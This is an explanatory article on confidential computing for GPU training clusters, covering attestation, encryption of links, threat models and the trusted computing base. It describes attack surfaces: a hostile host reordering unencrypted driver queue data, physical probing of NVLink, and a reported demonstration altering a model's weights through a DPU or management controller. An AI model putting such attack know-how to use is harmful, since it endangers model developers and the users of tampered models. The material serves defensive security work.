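# Confidential computing for multi-GPU servers and frontier training clusters

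## Confidential computing and large-scale training in brief

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running software on a machine without having to trust the machine's owner. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor must decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator with full rights over the machine can then normally read it. Confidential computing protects data during processing with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region whose memory the machine's owner, the host software and other tenants cannot read, or alter without detection. Chip makers first built TEEs into central processors (CPUs). In 2023 NVIDIA extended them to its Hopper generation of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence, and the later Blackwell generation has them too.

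Developers of large AI models can use confidential computing to protect their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which are files that a thief can copy. Many developers train on hardware that belongs to someone else, usually a cloud provider. This provider, or operator, controls the building, the hosts and the network. One confidential GPU can protect a small job from the operator, but a frontier model needs thousands of GPUs, and the data moving between them pass through switches, network cards and storage.

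### How one confidential GPU works

A GPU can run confidentially only with a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the host program that starts and manages virtual machines, can read everything in them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and that the CPU's memory controller encrypts data written to the machine's private memory. The hypervisor can still shut the machine down or refuse to start it, so NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), excludes denial of service from what the design defends against, along with sophisticated physical attacks.

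The hypervisor then assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine. The GPU must already be in confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset. During the boot after that reset, each piece of firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before letting it run. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together this sequence for the H100, a Hopper GPU, from driver source code, intercepted messages and NVIDIA's patents. Much of the firmware is closed, and they could not always determine which internal processor does which job.

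Confidential mode also raises a firewall around the GPU that blocks the host from the protected region of the GPU's memory and from most of the control registers, the small storage cells through which a host normally configures the chip. The model and its data sit unencrypted in the protected region so that the chip can compute on them at full speed. To measure the effect on the registers, Gu and colleagues read an H100's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, as an attacker on the host could. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 fields matter.

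Next the GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, sets up a secure session with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper who sees every message, and they derive all later keys from that secret. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted 6 keys for the processor that manages the GPU, 6 for its security processor and 32 for the copy engines that move data, with separate keys for each direction.

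A secure session offers little protection if the chip at the other end is fake or has altered firmware. Attestation addresses this with a signed report that identifies the device and lists its firmware, software and settings. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU, and the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the firmware changes. The H100's report holds 64 of them. The verifier, the service or program that judges the report, first follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute another, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then compares the measurements with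 the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version. Programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, can run on the GPU only after these checks succeed. A match establishes that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

The owner of a virtual machine can hold back anything valuable until the hardware has been checked. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a July 2026 NVIDIA article, describes a procedure in which a remote service checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together before secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, enter the virtual machine. For a single GPU this check happens once, at startup, but a large cluster must repeat it across thousands of devices and bind the results together.

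The CPU blocks devices from the virtual machine's private memory, and the GPU's firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory. The virtual machine therefore sets aside ordinary shared memory as a bounce buffer. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts a batch and writes it to the buffer. An engine on the GPU fetches the batch, decrypts it, checks it for tampering and stores it in protected memory. Results return by the same process in reverse. The operator can read the buffer at any time, but the data in it is encrypted.

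The cipher is AES-GCM, which encrypts a message and detects changes to it. The sender uses a 256-bit key, the message and a 96-bit number called the nonce to produce the ciphertext and a short tag. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and decryption fails if the two tags differ. The nonce makes identical messages produce different ciphertexts. It must never repeat under one key, because an eavesdropper who captures two messages with the same key and nonce learns how their contents differ and can work towards forging tags. NVIDIA's design avoids repeats by having each side keep a counter and advance it after every message. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the tag no longer matches because the receiver's counter has advanced. Several channels on an H100 copy engine share a key but keep separate counters, which is safe only if no two counters ever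 reach the same value.

The protection leaves some information exposed. Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory that carries commands between driver and GPU and found the commands encrypted but most of the bookkeeping data around them unencrypted. A hostile host could see when the driver made calls and could alter the queue's pointers so that calls ran out of order, twice or never. Transfer times also roughly indicated transfer size. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. They tested only one H100 with two driver versions, so newer hardware may behave differently.

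Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer. Two extensions of PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, let a virtual machine admit a GPU into its TEE and let hardware encrypt the connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it removes the extra copying, but the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and any PCIe switch between them must all support it.

The GPU clears its state when the work is over. Its keys last only for the session, which ends when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

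### How thousands of GPUs train one model

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of examples, and a program measures how wrong its predictions were. A backward pass through the model then computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates which way and how strongly to change it. An optimizer applies the changes. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes per number, each parameter and its two averages take 12 bytes of saved state, so a model with one trillion parameters needs 12 TB. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory, so it would take 42 of them to hold the state alone.

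Engineers split the work in several ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The groups must then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across GPUs, which exchange partial results inside every layer, many times per step. This needs the fastest links available. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive groups of GPUs, and data pass between groups only at the boundaries, forwards and then backwards.

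Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism. Part of such a model consists of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each piece of text to only a few of them. When the experts sit on different GPUs, every GPU may need to send data to every other. NVIDIA's account of the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, describes this traffic as bursty. Large flows collide on shared links, and a popular expert can receive data from many senders at once.

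The all-reduce operation adds up gradients across GPUs. Each GPU starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the totals. If four GPUs hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same parameter, all four finish with 10. There are several ways to organise the adding, and some use network switches to do part of it. In all of them, no GPU can finish until the contributions of all the others have arrived.

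This traffic travels over scale-up links, which join the GPUs within a server or rack, and a scale-out network, which joins servers and racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA's scale-up link is NVLink, and its NVSwitch chips connect every GPU to every other. Tensor-parallel exchanges normally stay on the scale-up links because they are so frequent. The scale-out network carries gradient sums between copies of the model, as well as pipeline and expert traffic when a model spans more than one rack. A smaller stream of training examples, commands and completion signals runs between each CPU and its GPUs. In confidential mode, this is the stream that passes through the bounce buffer.

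### The example cluster

The example cluster, used here to count devices and estimate transfer times, has 114 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 racks with 8,208 GPUs and 4,104 CPUs. It trains the one-trillion-parameter model, which has 12 TB of saved state. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, part of its reference design, each rack holds 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. A compute tray contains four Blackwell Ultra GPUs, two Grace CPUs, four ConnectX-8 network cards (NICs), and one BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor. The NICs carry traffic between GPUs in different trays and racks, and the DPU carries storage and management traffic. A switch tray contains two NVSwitch chips.

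| Component | One rack | 114 racks | Link | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra GPU | 72 | 8,208 | NVLink to the switch chips | 1.8 TB/s per GPU, 130 TB/s per rack |
| NVSwitch chip | 18 | 2,052 | NVLink, one link to each GPU | 100 GB/s per link |
| Grace CPU | 36 | 4,104 | NVLink-C2C to its two GPUs | 900 GB/s per CPU |
| ConnectX-8 NIC | 72 | 8,208 | Scale-out network | 800 Gb/s per NIC |
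| BlueField-3 DPU | 18 | 2,052 | Storage and management network | up to 400 Gb/s per DPU |

Network speeds in the table are in gigabits (Gb) and NVLink speeds are in gigabytes (GB); a gigabyte is eight gigabits. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* to the same design confirms the device counts for one to eight racks, but it prints the NIC and DPU speeds in gigabytes, evidently by mistake. NVIDIA quotes both 400 and about 480 Gb/s for the DPU, and the table uses the lower figure. The 900 GB/s between CPU and GPUs comes from NVIDIA's guide to the earlier GB200 rack, which also pairs each Grace CPU with two GPUs. The NVLink figures add both directions, so a GPU can send at 0.9 TB/s over NVLink, compared with 0.1 TB/s through its NIC. The table omits scale-out switches because their number depends on the network's layout. NVIDIA's eight-rack design uses 44 for the traffic between GPUs.

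If each rack holds one full copy of the model, the simplest arrangement, each GPU keeps 167 GB of saved state and is responsible for about 14 billion parameters. At four bytes per gradient, it has 56 GB to sum with the matching GPUs in the 113 other racks. Common all-reduce methods make each GPU send roughly twice its own share, so about 110 GB leaves through each NIC in every step, which takes 1.1 seconds at the full 800 Gb/s. If encryption halved the usable speed, the transfer would take another 1.1 seconds, which would lengthen each step unless the software could overlap it with computation. Real runs reduce the volume in various ways and overlap much of the traffic with computation, so this figure is only a baseline.

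Every GPU waits for the others at each all-reduce, so the cluster is as slow as its slowest member. If each GPU runs late in one step out of 10,000, a cluster of 8,208 GPUs will have at least one late GPU in more than half of all steps. If each GPU fails on average once in five years, the cluster will lose one about every five hours, and the job will have to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. NVIDIA reports from its benchmark work that small variations in how fast CPUs issue commands can cascade into larger delays above 2,000 GPUs. Its engineers removed the CPU from the critical path by packaging an entire training step as one unit of work on the GPU. The same change ought to help in confidential mode, where launching work takes longer and small launches are slowed the most, though NVIDIA's published measurements of that slowdown cover running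 finished models, not training.

The example cluster is a realistic size. In MLPerf Training 6.0, cloud companies working with NVIDIA used up to 8,192 GPUs, only 16 fewer than the example. One entry trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, to the benchmark's target in 2.02 minutes on GB300 racks. NVIDIA does not mention confidential mode for any of these results, so they are evidence only about scale. Runs of a few minutes also show little about failures that build up over weeks.

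It is unclear whether the GB300 rack can run in confidential mode. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur requires an Intel or AMD processor, but the rack uses NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. NVIDIA supports confidential mode with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 servers. The GB300 rack is not on *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential containers. However, NVIDIA's guide to the GB200 rack advertises encrypted NVLink as a feature of Blackwell chips in general. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the lack of support in that small desktop machine extended to all chips that combine Grace and Blackwell. The reply was that it was "specific to the GB10", the desktop's chip. Support is clearer for the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA presents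 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

Even if one rack were fully confidential, that would still leave the scale-out network, the storage and the other 113 racks to account for. The example cluster contains a total of 24,624 GPUs, CPUs, switch chips, NICs and DPUs, not counting its scale-out switches, management controllers and disks. Which of these devices and the links between them does hardware isolation cover?

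## Deciding which parts of the cluster must be trusted

Hardware isolation does not have to cover all 24,624 devices. How much it must cover depends on whom the developer wants to keep out, so the first step is to list each adversary and what it can reach. The second is to identify the components that will handle plaintext (unencrypted data). These belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A single failure in the TCB can break the protection, so designers try to keep it small.

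### Four adversaries

The weakest adversary is another tenant, a customer who shares the operator's network and sometimes its servers. An ordinary hypervisor already keeps tenants' virtual machines apart, and a confidential virtual machine should protect its contents even if another tenant takes over the hypervisor. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential virtual machines at once on an eight-GPU B300 server, giving two GPUs to each. Each machine could reach only its own GPUs, and neither could reach the network cards the host uses to manage the NVLink switches. The next customer must also be unable to read data left in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues found that, in confidential mode, the H100's security processor overwrites freed memory with zeros and checks a signature on each command to do so. To protect against other tenants, a developer needs encryption on every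 link it shares with them, including the scale-out network unless it rents the whole cluster. It also needs attestation of the CPU and GPU, in case an earlier customer altered their firmware.

The operator's remote administrators can do much more. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and who can load different firmware onto a GPU, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, and record or alter the traffic between it and the CPU. Administrators also have the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a technician who logs in to it gets the equivalent of a screen and keyboard on the server, along with power control and firmware updates. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs block the BMC from every path to customer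 data and give it only general health information. They also disable the chip's normal debugging port.

To keep administrators out, a developer has to encrypt storage and the traffic over PCIe, NVLink and the scale-out network, and attest every component that handles plaintext. The attestation has to cover settings as well as firmware. For example, NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer-tools mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters. Full confidential mode turns these counters off because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

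Someone with physical access, such as a technician or a burglar, can also attach equipment to the wires. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat basic physical attacks as in scope, such as attaching a device that records traffic on the PCIe or memory bus. Sophisticated attacks are out of scope, and Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A developer worried about physical access needs to encrypt the server's memory and the traffic on every cable, and needs attestation that identifies individual devices so that it can detect a substitute. Since 2025, physical attacks on server memory have weakened attestation's guarantees.

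The H100 does not encrypt its memory, and sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs do. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the Blackwell B100 does, but the researchers had no B100 in confidential mode to test. Yin and Wang, who did test Blackwell GPUs, describe the memory as firewalled but unencrypted. However, they rely on work by Gu and colleagues, who studied only the H100. The question matters mainly for attacks on the chip package, which NVIDIA excludes from its threat model.

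The hardest adversary to defend against is a government or an insider acting through the operator, who can combine remote and physical access and may have months to use them. The developer then has to encrypt everything and keep the operator from controlling the verifier or the key service, which releases decryption keys once the verifier has accepted a machine. Using NVIDIA's remote attestation service moves this trust from the operator to NVIDIA. A government with power over a chip maker might obtain altered firmware with a valid signature, and attestation would probably accept it because the signature and the reference values come from the same company.

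The operator can still shut the job down, even on a dedicated server whose software the developer manages, as with NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the distrust between operators and tenants as mutual, since a tenant's workload may contain malicious code that tries to break into the host. An operator therefore has good reason to keep control of the management controllers and DPUs, although a developer would like to inspect or exclude them. Outsiders who want proof of what a developer trained must treat the developer as an adversary, which requires a different design.

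### Which devices handle plaintext

CPUs and GPUs have to handle plaintext because they compute on it. So does the software inside the confidential virtual machine, which includes a whole guest operating system, the GPU driver and the training code. The hypervisor is outside the trust boundary. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over also defeats the GPU's protection. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers reduces the amount of trusted code by running each application in its own small virtual machine with a minimal guest system, but it does not address flaws in the application itself.

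Whether the NVLink switches must be trusted depends on the GPU generation. In Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode for eight GPUs, traffic crosses four switch chips unencrypted, so those chips are in the TCB. NVIDIA permits the mode only when one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs, so that no other tenant uses the switches. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. For confidential multi-GPU work, Gu and colleagues call for separate keys for each pair of GPUs. With such keys, a switch between two GPUs carries only ciphertext.

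A network card (NIC) must be trusted with plaintext if it encrypts gradients for the GPU, but it handles only ciphertext if the data leaves the GPU already encrypted. The same choice arises for DPUs and the storage traffic they carry. Encrypting on the cards saves the processors some work, but in the example cluster it adds 8,208 NICs to the TCB. Switches that add up gradients are harder to keep out of the TCB, because a switch cannot ordinarily add encrypted numbers.

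A device that carries only ciphertext can still delay or drop messages and record their size and timing. If it alters or resends a message, the receiver's check fails. Delay is a serious threat in training because a single switch that drops one GPU's messages can stall all 8,208 GPUs at the next all-reduce, and the developer may be unable to tell sabotage from a faulty cable. But a stall does not reveal or change the weights, so the developer can leave such devices out of the TCB and treat them as a reliability problem.

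Some parts of the TCB never touch the training data. A compromised verifier could approve an impostor machine, and a compromised key service could give that machine the key to a checkpoint. The scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs, needs less trust if the key service checks every machine itself. If the key service instead accepts the scheduler's list of members, the scheduler is part of the TCB.

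### Counting the TCB

The table gives chip counts for four system sizes. CPUs and GPUs are always in the TCB, while the devices in the third column are in it only if they handle plaintext. The table omits a single-GPU machine's share of the server's network cards.

| Size | CPUs and GPUs | Switch chips, NICs and DPUs | Software and services that come with this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 2 | not counted | guest operating system, GPU driver, verifier, key service |
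| Eight-GPU B300 server | 10 | 2 switch chips, plus NICs | switch firmware, NVLink management software |
| GB300 rack | 108 | 108 | NIC and DPU firmware, 18 compute trays that boot separately |
| Example cluster | 12,312 | 12,312 | scale-out switches, scheduler, shared storage, 2,052 trays asking for keys |

Going from one GPU to eight adds switches and the software that configures them. On the B300 server, Fabric Manager and a companion program run on the operator's host and configure the switches before the tenant's virtual machine starts. According to Yin and Wang, the tenant can then verify the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' reports and confidential mode, and the health and layout of the NVLink connections as they appear from inside the virtual machine. It cannot verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. With NVLink encrypted, a bad route should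 deliver only ciphertext to the wrong place. But the tenant still depends on the host in a way that a single-GPU tenant does not, and Yin and Wang want cloud platforms to disclose this. They suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can itself be attested.

Each rack has 18 compute trays that boot separately, so each needs attestation. NVLink traffic also leaves these trays to reach switches in 9 separate switch trays. If every compute and switch tray has one management controller, there are 27 controllers in the rack and 3,078 in the cluster. These controllers need not be in the TCB as long as the GPUs and CPUs actually block their access to the protected workload.

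Protection in today's designs mostly ends at the edge of the rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a protected path through the CPU, the PCIe link, GPU memory and NVLink that includes no network card. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers does not cover the network between applications, so applications must set up their own secure channels. A training cluster consists largely of such connections, so the developer has to add this protection itself.

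The number of companies whose signing keys matter grows more slowly than the number of devices. On the B300 server, the developer relies on keys from NVIDIA and the CPU maker, and the server's manufacturer may sign the motherboard and BMC firmware. In the GB300 rack, NVIDIA supplies all five kinds of device counted, so one stolen NVIDIA signing key could endanger all of them. Scale-out switches and storage may add more companies. Chip counts also leave out a lot of code. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking this hardware, says one AI server contains dozens of components and thousands of binaries.

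### The odds across thousands of devices

Suppose an attacker has compromised each of n devices with probability p, independently of the others. All n devices are then uncompromised with probability (1−p)^n, so the attacker has compromised at least one with probability 1−(1−p)^n.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.02% for one GPU and its CPU, 0.1% for the 10 processors in the eight-GPU server, 1.1% for the 108 in a rack and 71% for the 12,312 in the example cluster. The cluster's figure rises to 91% if its switch chips, NICs and DPUs also handle plaintext. For the processors alone, keeping the cluster's risk at 1% would require p to be about one in 1.2 million.

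These figures are misleading because the devices are not independent. All 8,208 GPUs would normally run the same firmware, so a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely on one probably works on all of them. The chance that such a flaw exists doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so the formula exaggerates how fast this risk grows with cluster size. It also understates the damage, because the attacker gets every GPU at once. Management controllers have the same weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. The formula suits attacks that require someone to handle each device, such as swapping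 a card or attaching a probe.

It also treats every compromise as equally bad. If each rack holds one copy of the model, a single GPU holds about 1.4% of the weights, so an attacker who can read its memory gets that share plus whatever neighbouring GPUs send it. An attacker who can change what that GPU computes can do far more damage. The matching GPUs in the 113 other racks apply sums that include its gradients, so one bad GPU can corrupt every copy of the model.

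### An attack through the management hardware

In October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of an attack that starts below the operating system. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. The attacker enters through a DPU or a management controller and changes a running model's weights in memory, which changes its answers. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The researchers said the attack took less than a minute and the user would notice nothing.

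The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the DPU or controller, and someone must have switched off certain security settings. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such protections depend on how well they are configured. Two outside hardware experts whom CNN consulted found the work credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, compared it to other attacks in which a device reads and writes a computer's memory directly.

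The accounts describe an attack on a finished model and do not report that confidential mode was on. A confidential virtual machine strongly protects memory, because the CPU blocks a DPU from accessing private memory. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that confidential computing is needed than that it has a weakness. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's view that firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices all help control a running model's state. A developer who checks only the operating system would miss most of these. An attack during training could also do longer-lasting harm, because the next checkpoint would save the altered weights.

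The finding fits poorly with NVIDIA's presentation of its DPUs as a separate trusted domain in each server that keeps security services away from the host. In the coming Vera Rubin generation, the DPU will also manage the network between GPUs, and NVIDIA stresses that tenants will have no control over these functions. This makes sense for an operator worried about its tenants, but it puts a powerful device under the adversary's control if a developer's concern is the operator. The safest course for that developer is to send only ciphertext through the DPU.

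The PCIe extensions that remove the bounce buffer could undo some of this protection. Gu and colleagues note that, under Intel's version, a device with direct access to private memory has to be part of the TCB. Adding a GPU to the TCB increases the risk little, since it already handles plaintext. If a developer also adds NICs or DPUs for speed, a compromised card could read whatever private memory the virtual machine has opened to it.

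### Whether a large TCB defeats the purpose

Sceptics can argue that a TEE is useful because it contains few parts, and that a TEE with 12,312 processors has lost that advantage. Outsiders cannot inspect the closed firmware, and Gu and colleagues argue that NVIDIA has made the design more complex and easier to attack by trying to keep old software working. They also cite a dozen papers since 2022 on security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, the technologies that the whole arrangement depends on. A developer who overestimates the protection might also move a valuable model into a data centre it would otherwise have avoided.

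The opposing argument compares the confidential cluster with the same cluster without confidential mode. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) takes this view, arguing that removing the hypervisor from the TCB lets developers run large-scale training on infrastructure they do not trust. Without confidential mode, a developer renting a cluster trusts the same CPUs, GPUs and firmware, plus the hypervisor, the host operating system, the management controllers and every administrator who can log in. Confidential mode removes the hypervisor and the other additional items from the TCB, but adds the verifier, the key service and the code for encryption and attestation.

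The second argument is stronger against other tenants and remote administrators, because an administrator who once needed only a login now has to exploit a flaw in the hardware, its firmware or the guest software. It is much weaker against a government with physical access, which can pick one device out of thousands to attack, and one may be enough to corrupt the model. A developer who owns its data centre and vets its staff may gain little by moving to a rented confidential cluster.

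The developer can shrink the TCB by encrypting data before it leaves each GPU and decrypting it only inside another TEE. The NICs, DPUs and switch chips then carry ciphertext, and the number of trusted chips falls from 24,624 to 12,312. The remaining chips compute on the plaintext and must still be trusted, so the developer must attest each of them before releasing any keys.

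## Isolating a server with several GPUs

Developers build and check a confidential cluster one server at a time, choosing from a few arrangements for each server. A confidential virtual machine can control one GPU or, on some hardware, up to eight. Developers can also package the work as containers or, since October 2026, run it directly on a dedicated server with no hypervisor. The choice depends mostly on the GPU's generation, whether someone might tap a wire inside the server, and who should run the host software.

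### One GPU per virtual machine

In single-GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives one whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA introduced the mode with Hopper and later added Blackwell. According to the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), driver version 580 added support for several such virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. These GPUs cannot exchange data directly. Data has to leave one GPU through a bounce buffer, cross to the other virtual machine over a connection that the developer encrypts, and enter the second GPU through another bounce buffer.

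That is too slow for training a large model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which can hold the saved state of at most 6.7 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, with no room for gradients or intermediate results. The example cluster's one-trillion-parameter model would need 150 H100s for its state alone. The mode suits running or fine-tuning small models.

### Protected PCIe on eight Hopper GPUs

Protected PCIe gives all eight GPUs in an HGX H100 or H200 server, plus the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Data between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through an encrypted bounce buffer. To improve performance, NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink. It also extended attestation to cover the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

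Giving one virtual machine every device on the NVLink connections keeps other tenants away from the plaintext, but it does not stop an attacker from probing the wires. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could capture NVLink traffic. The reply confirmed the risk but listed obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain an analyser that can decode it. Inserting one would probably require modifying the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice errors or a slowdown. The reply described Protected PCIe mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

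These obstacles would probably stop a technician with an hour's access to the building. They might not stop a government that can build an analyser and prepare a server before the developer rents it. Errors are also weak evidence of tampering in a large cluster, where a developer could easily attribute them to a faulty link.

NVIDIA supports the mode only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers. A cluster of 8,208 GPUs built this way would have 1,026 servers and 4,104 switch chips that handle plaintext. The GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, not over PCIe. The only communication library that works is NCCL, NVIDIA's library for operations such as all-reduce. Programs cannot use CUDA's mechanism for sharing GPU memory between processes, and NVIDIA's Nsight profiler does not run.

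Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running, so the only way to get new keys is to shut it down and start another. Each virtual copy engine on the H100 has a limited supply of nonces for transfers to and from the CPU. When the supply runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Crashing is safer than reusing a nonce, but it would interrupt a training run. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. NVIDIA gives no figure for how long the nonces last. A GPU fails about every five hours in the example cluster, but restarting one server does not renew the keys in the others, so the developer would have to schedule restarts across the whole cluster.

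### Up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink

Blackwell servers can encrypt the traffic that Protected PCIe leaves exposed, but the software arrived later than the chips. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software supported only one B200 GPU per virtual machine and could not yet rotate keys. By July 2026 NVIDIA listed the B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. The cloud company Corvex (2026) says it has put B200 servers into production this way, with Intel's attestation service checking both the CPU and the GPUs.

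Unlike Protected PCIe, this mode lets virtual machines share a server, as in Yin and Wang's test on a B300. But tenants still depend on the operator's Fabric Manager program.

NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for ordinary PCIe servers, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The entry for the B200 contains no such statement. This contrast is weak evidence for Yin and Wang's view that the memory of the larger Blackwell GPUs is firewalled but unencrypted.

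### What software loses in confidential mode

NVIDIA advertises that customers can move any model into a protected environment without code changes, but on the same page it limits this claim to "many supported workloads". *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the changes NVIDIA had to make to the CUDA runtime and several layers of its drivers to let existing programs run this way. Programs still cannot register their own CPU memory for fast GPU access, because the GPU has no direct path to the virtual machine's private memory. They also cannot share memory with graphics software or use several kinds of copy between the CPU and GPU.

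For a training cluster, the most serious limitation of the August 2025 release is the lack of GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode, separately from the features it might enable later. Without it, gradients sent to another server must first pass through the bounce buffer and the virtual machine. At the example job's 110 GB per GPU, an eight-GPU server would send about 880 GB through its CPUs in every step and receive the same amount.

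In confidential mode, NVIDIA's standard function for measuring the time between two GPU events does not work, so tools that use it to find slow operations need another clock. FlashInfer, a library for running language models, now reads a timer register on the GPU instead. NVIDIA also found that many copies that normally run in the background make the program wait in this mode. Developers of SGLang, another system for running models, moved some of these copies to a separate worker. A training program that loads its next batch while the GPU is computing could need a similar fix.

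### Removing the bounce buffer

Two PCIe extensions can remove the bounce buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the connection in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine admit a device to its TEE.

The CPU's security firmware and the GPU first authenticate each other's messages and agree on keys for the link. The GPU then locks its configuration so that the host can no longer change how the virtual machine reaches it. The virtual machine requests signed evidence of the GPU's identity, firmware and locked settings. If the evidence passes, the virtual machine accepts the GPU, and the CPU lets the GPU read and write the memory that the virtual machine has opened to it. If the host later tampers with a locked setting, the GPU's interface enters an error state and the virtual machine must repeat the process.

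After that, the GPU reads data directly from private memory, and the link hardware encrypts each packet in transit. Commands can stay in private memory too, which should hide some of the bookkeeping that Gu and colleagues could read and alter on the H100. Packet addresses normally remain readable so that switches can route the packets.

Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass IDE traffic through without decrypting it. Such switches are common in large servers. Sample output from an H100 server in the *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) shows four PCI devices between the CPU and the GPU.

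Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, and Intel and AMD have CPU extensions for it, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively. However, every mode in NVIDIA's August 2025 release still used a bounce buffer. In July 2026 NVIDIA still named reduced bandwidth between CPU and GPU as one of the two main causes of slowdown on Blackwell. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for containers gives CPU models and kernel versions but does not mention TDISP. A developer should therefore assume that a server uses a bounce buffer unless the supplier can show otherwise.

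The example cluster is different because its Grace CPUs connect to their GPUs over NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. NVIDIA expects NVLink-C2C and NVLink to make confidential mode fast on the later Vera Rubin racks.

### Confidential Containers

Many companies run their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and use Kubernetes to assign groups of containers, called pods, to servers. Ordinary pods share the host's operating system, so an administrator of the host can look inside them. NVIDIA's Confidential Containers design uses the open-source Kata Containers software to start each pod in its own confidential virtual machine.

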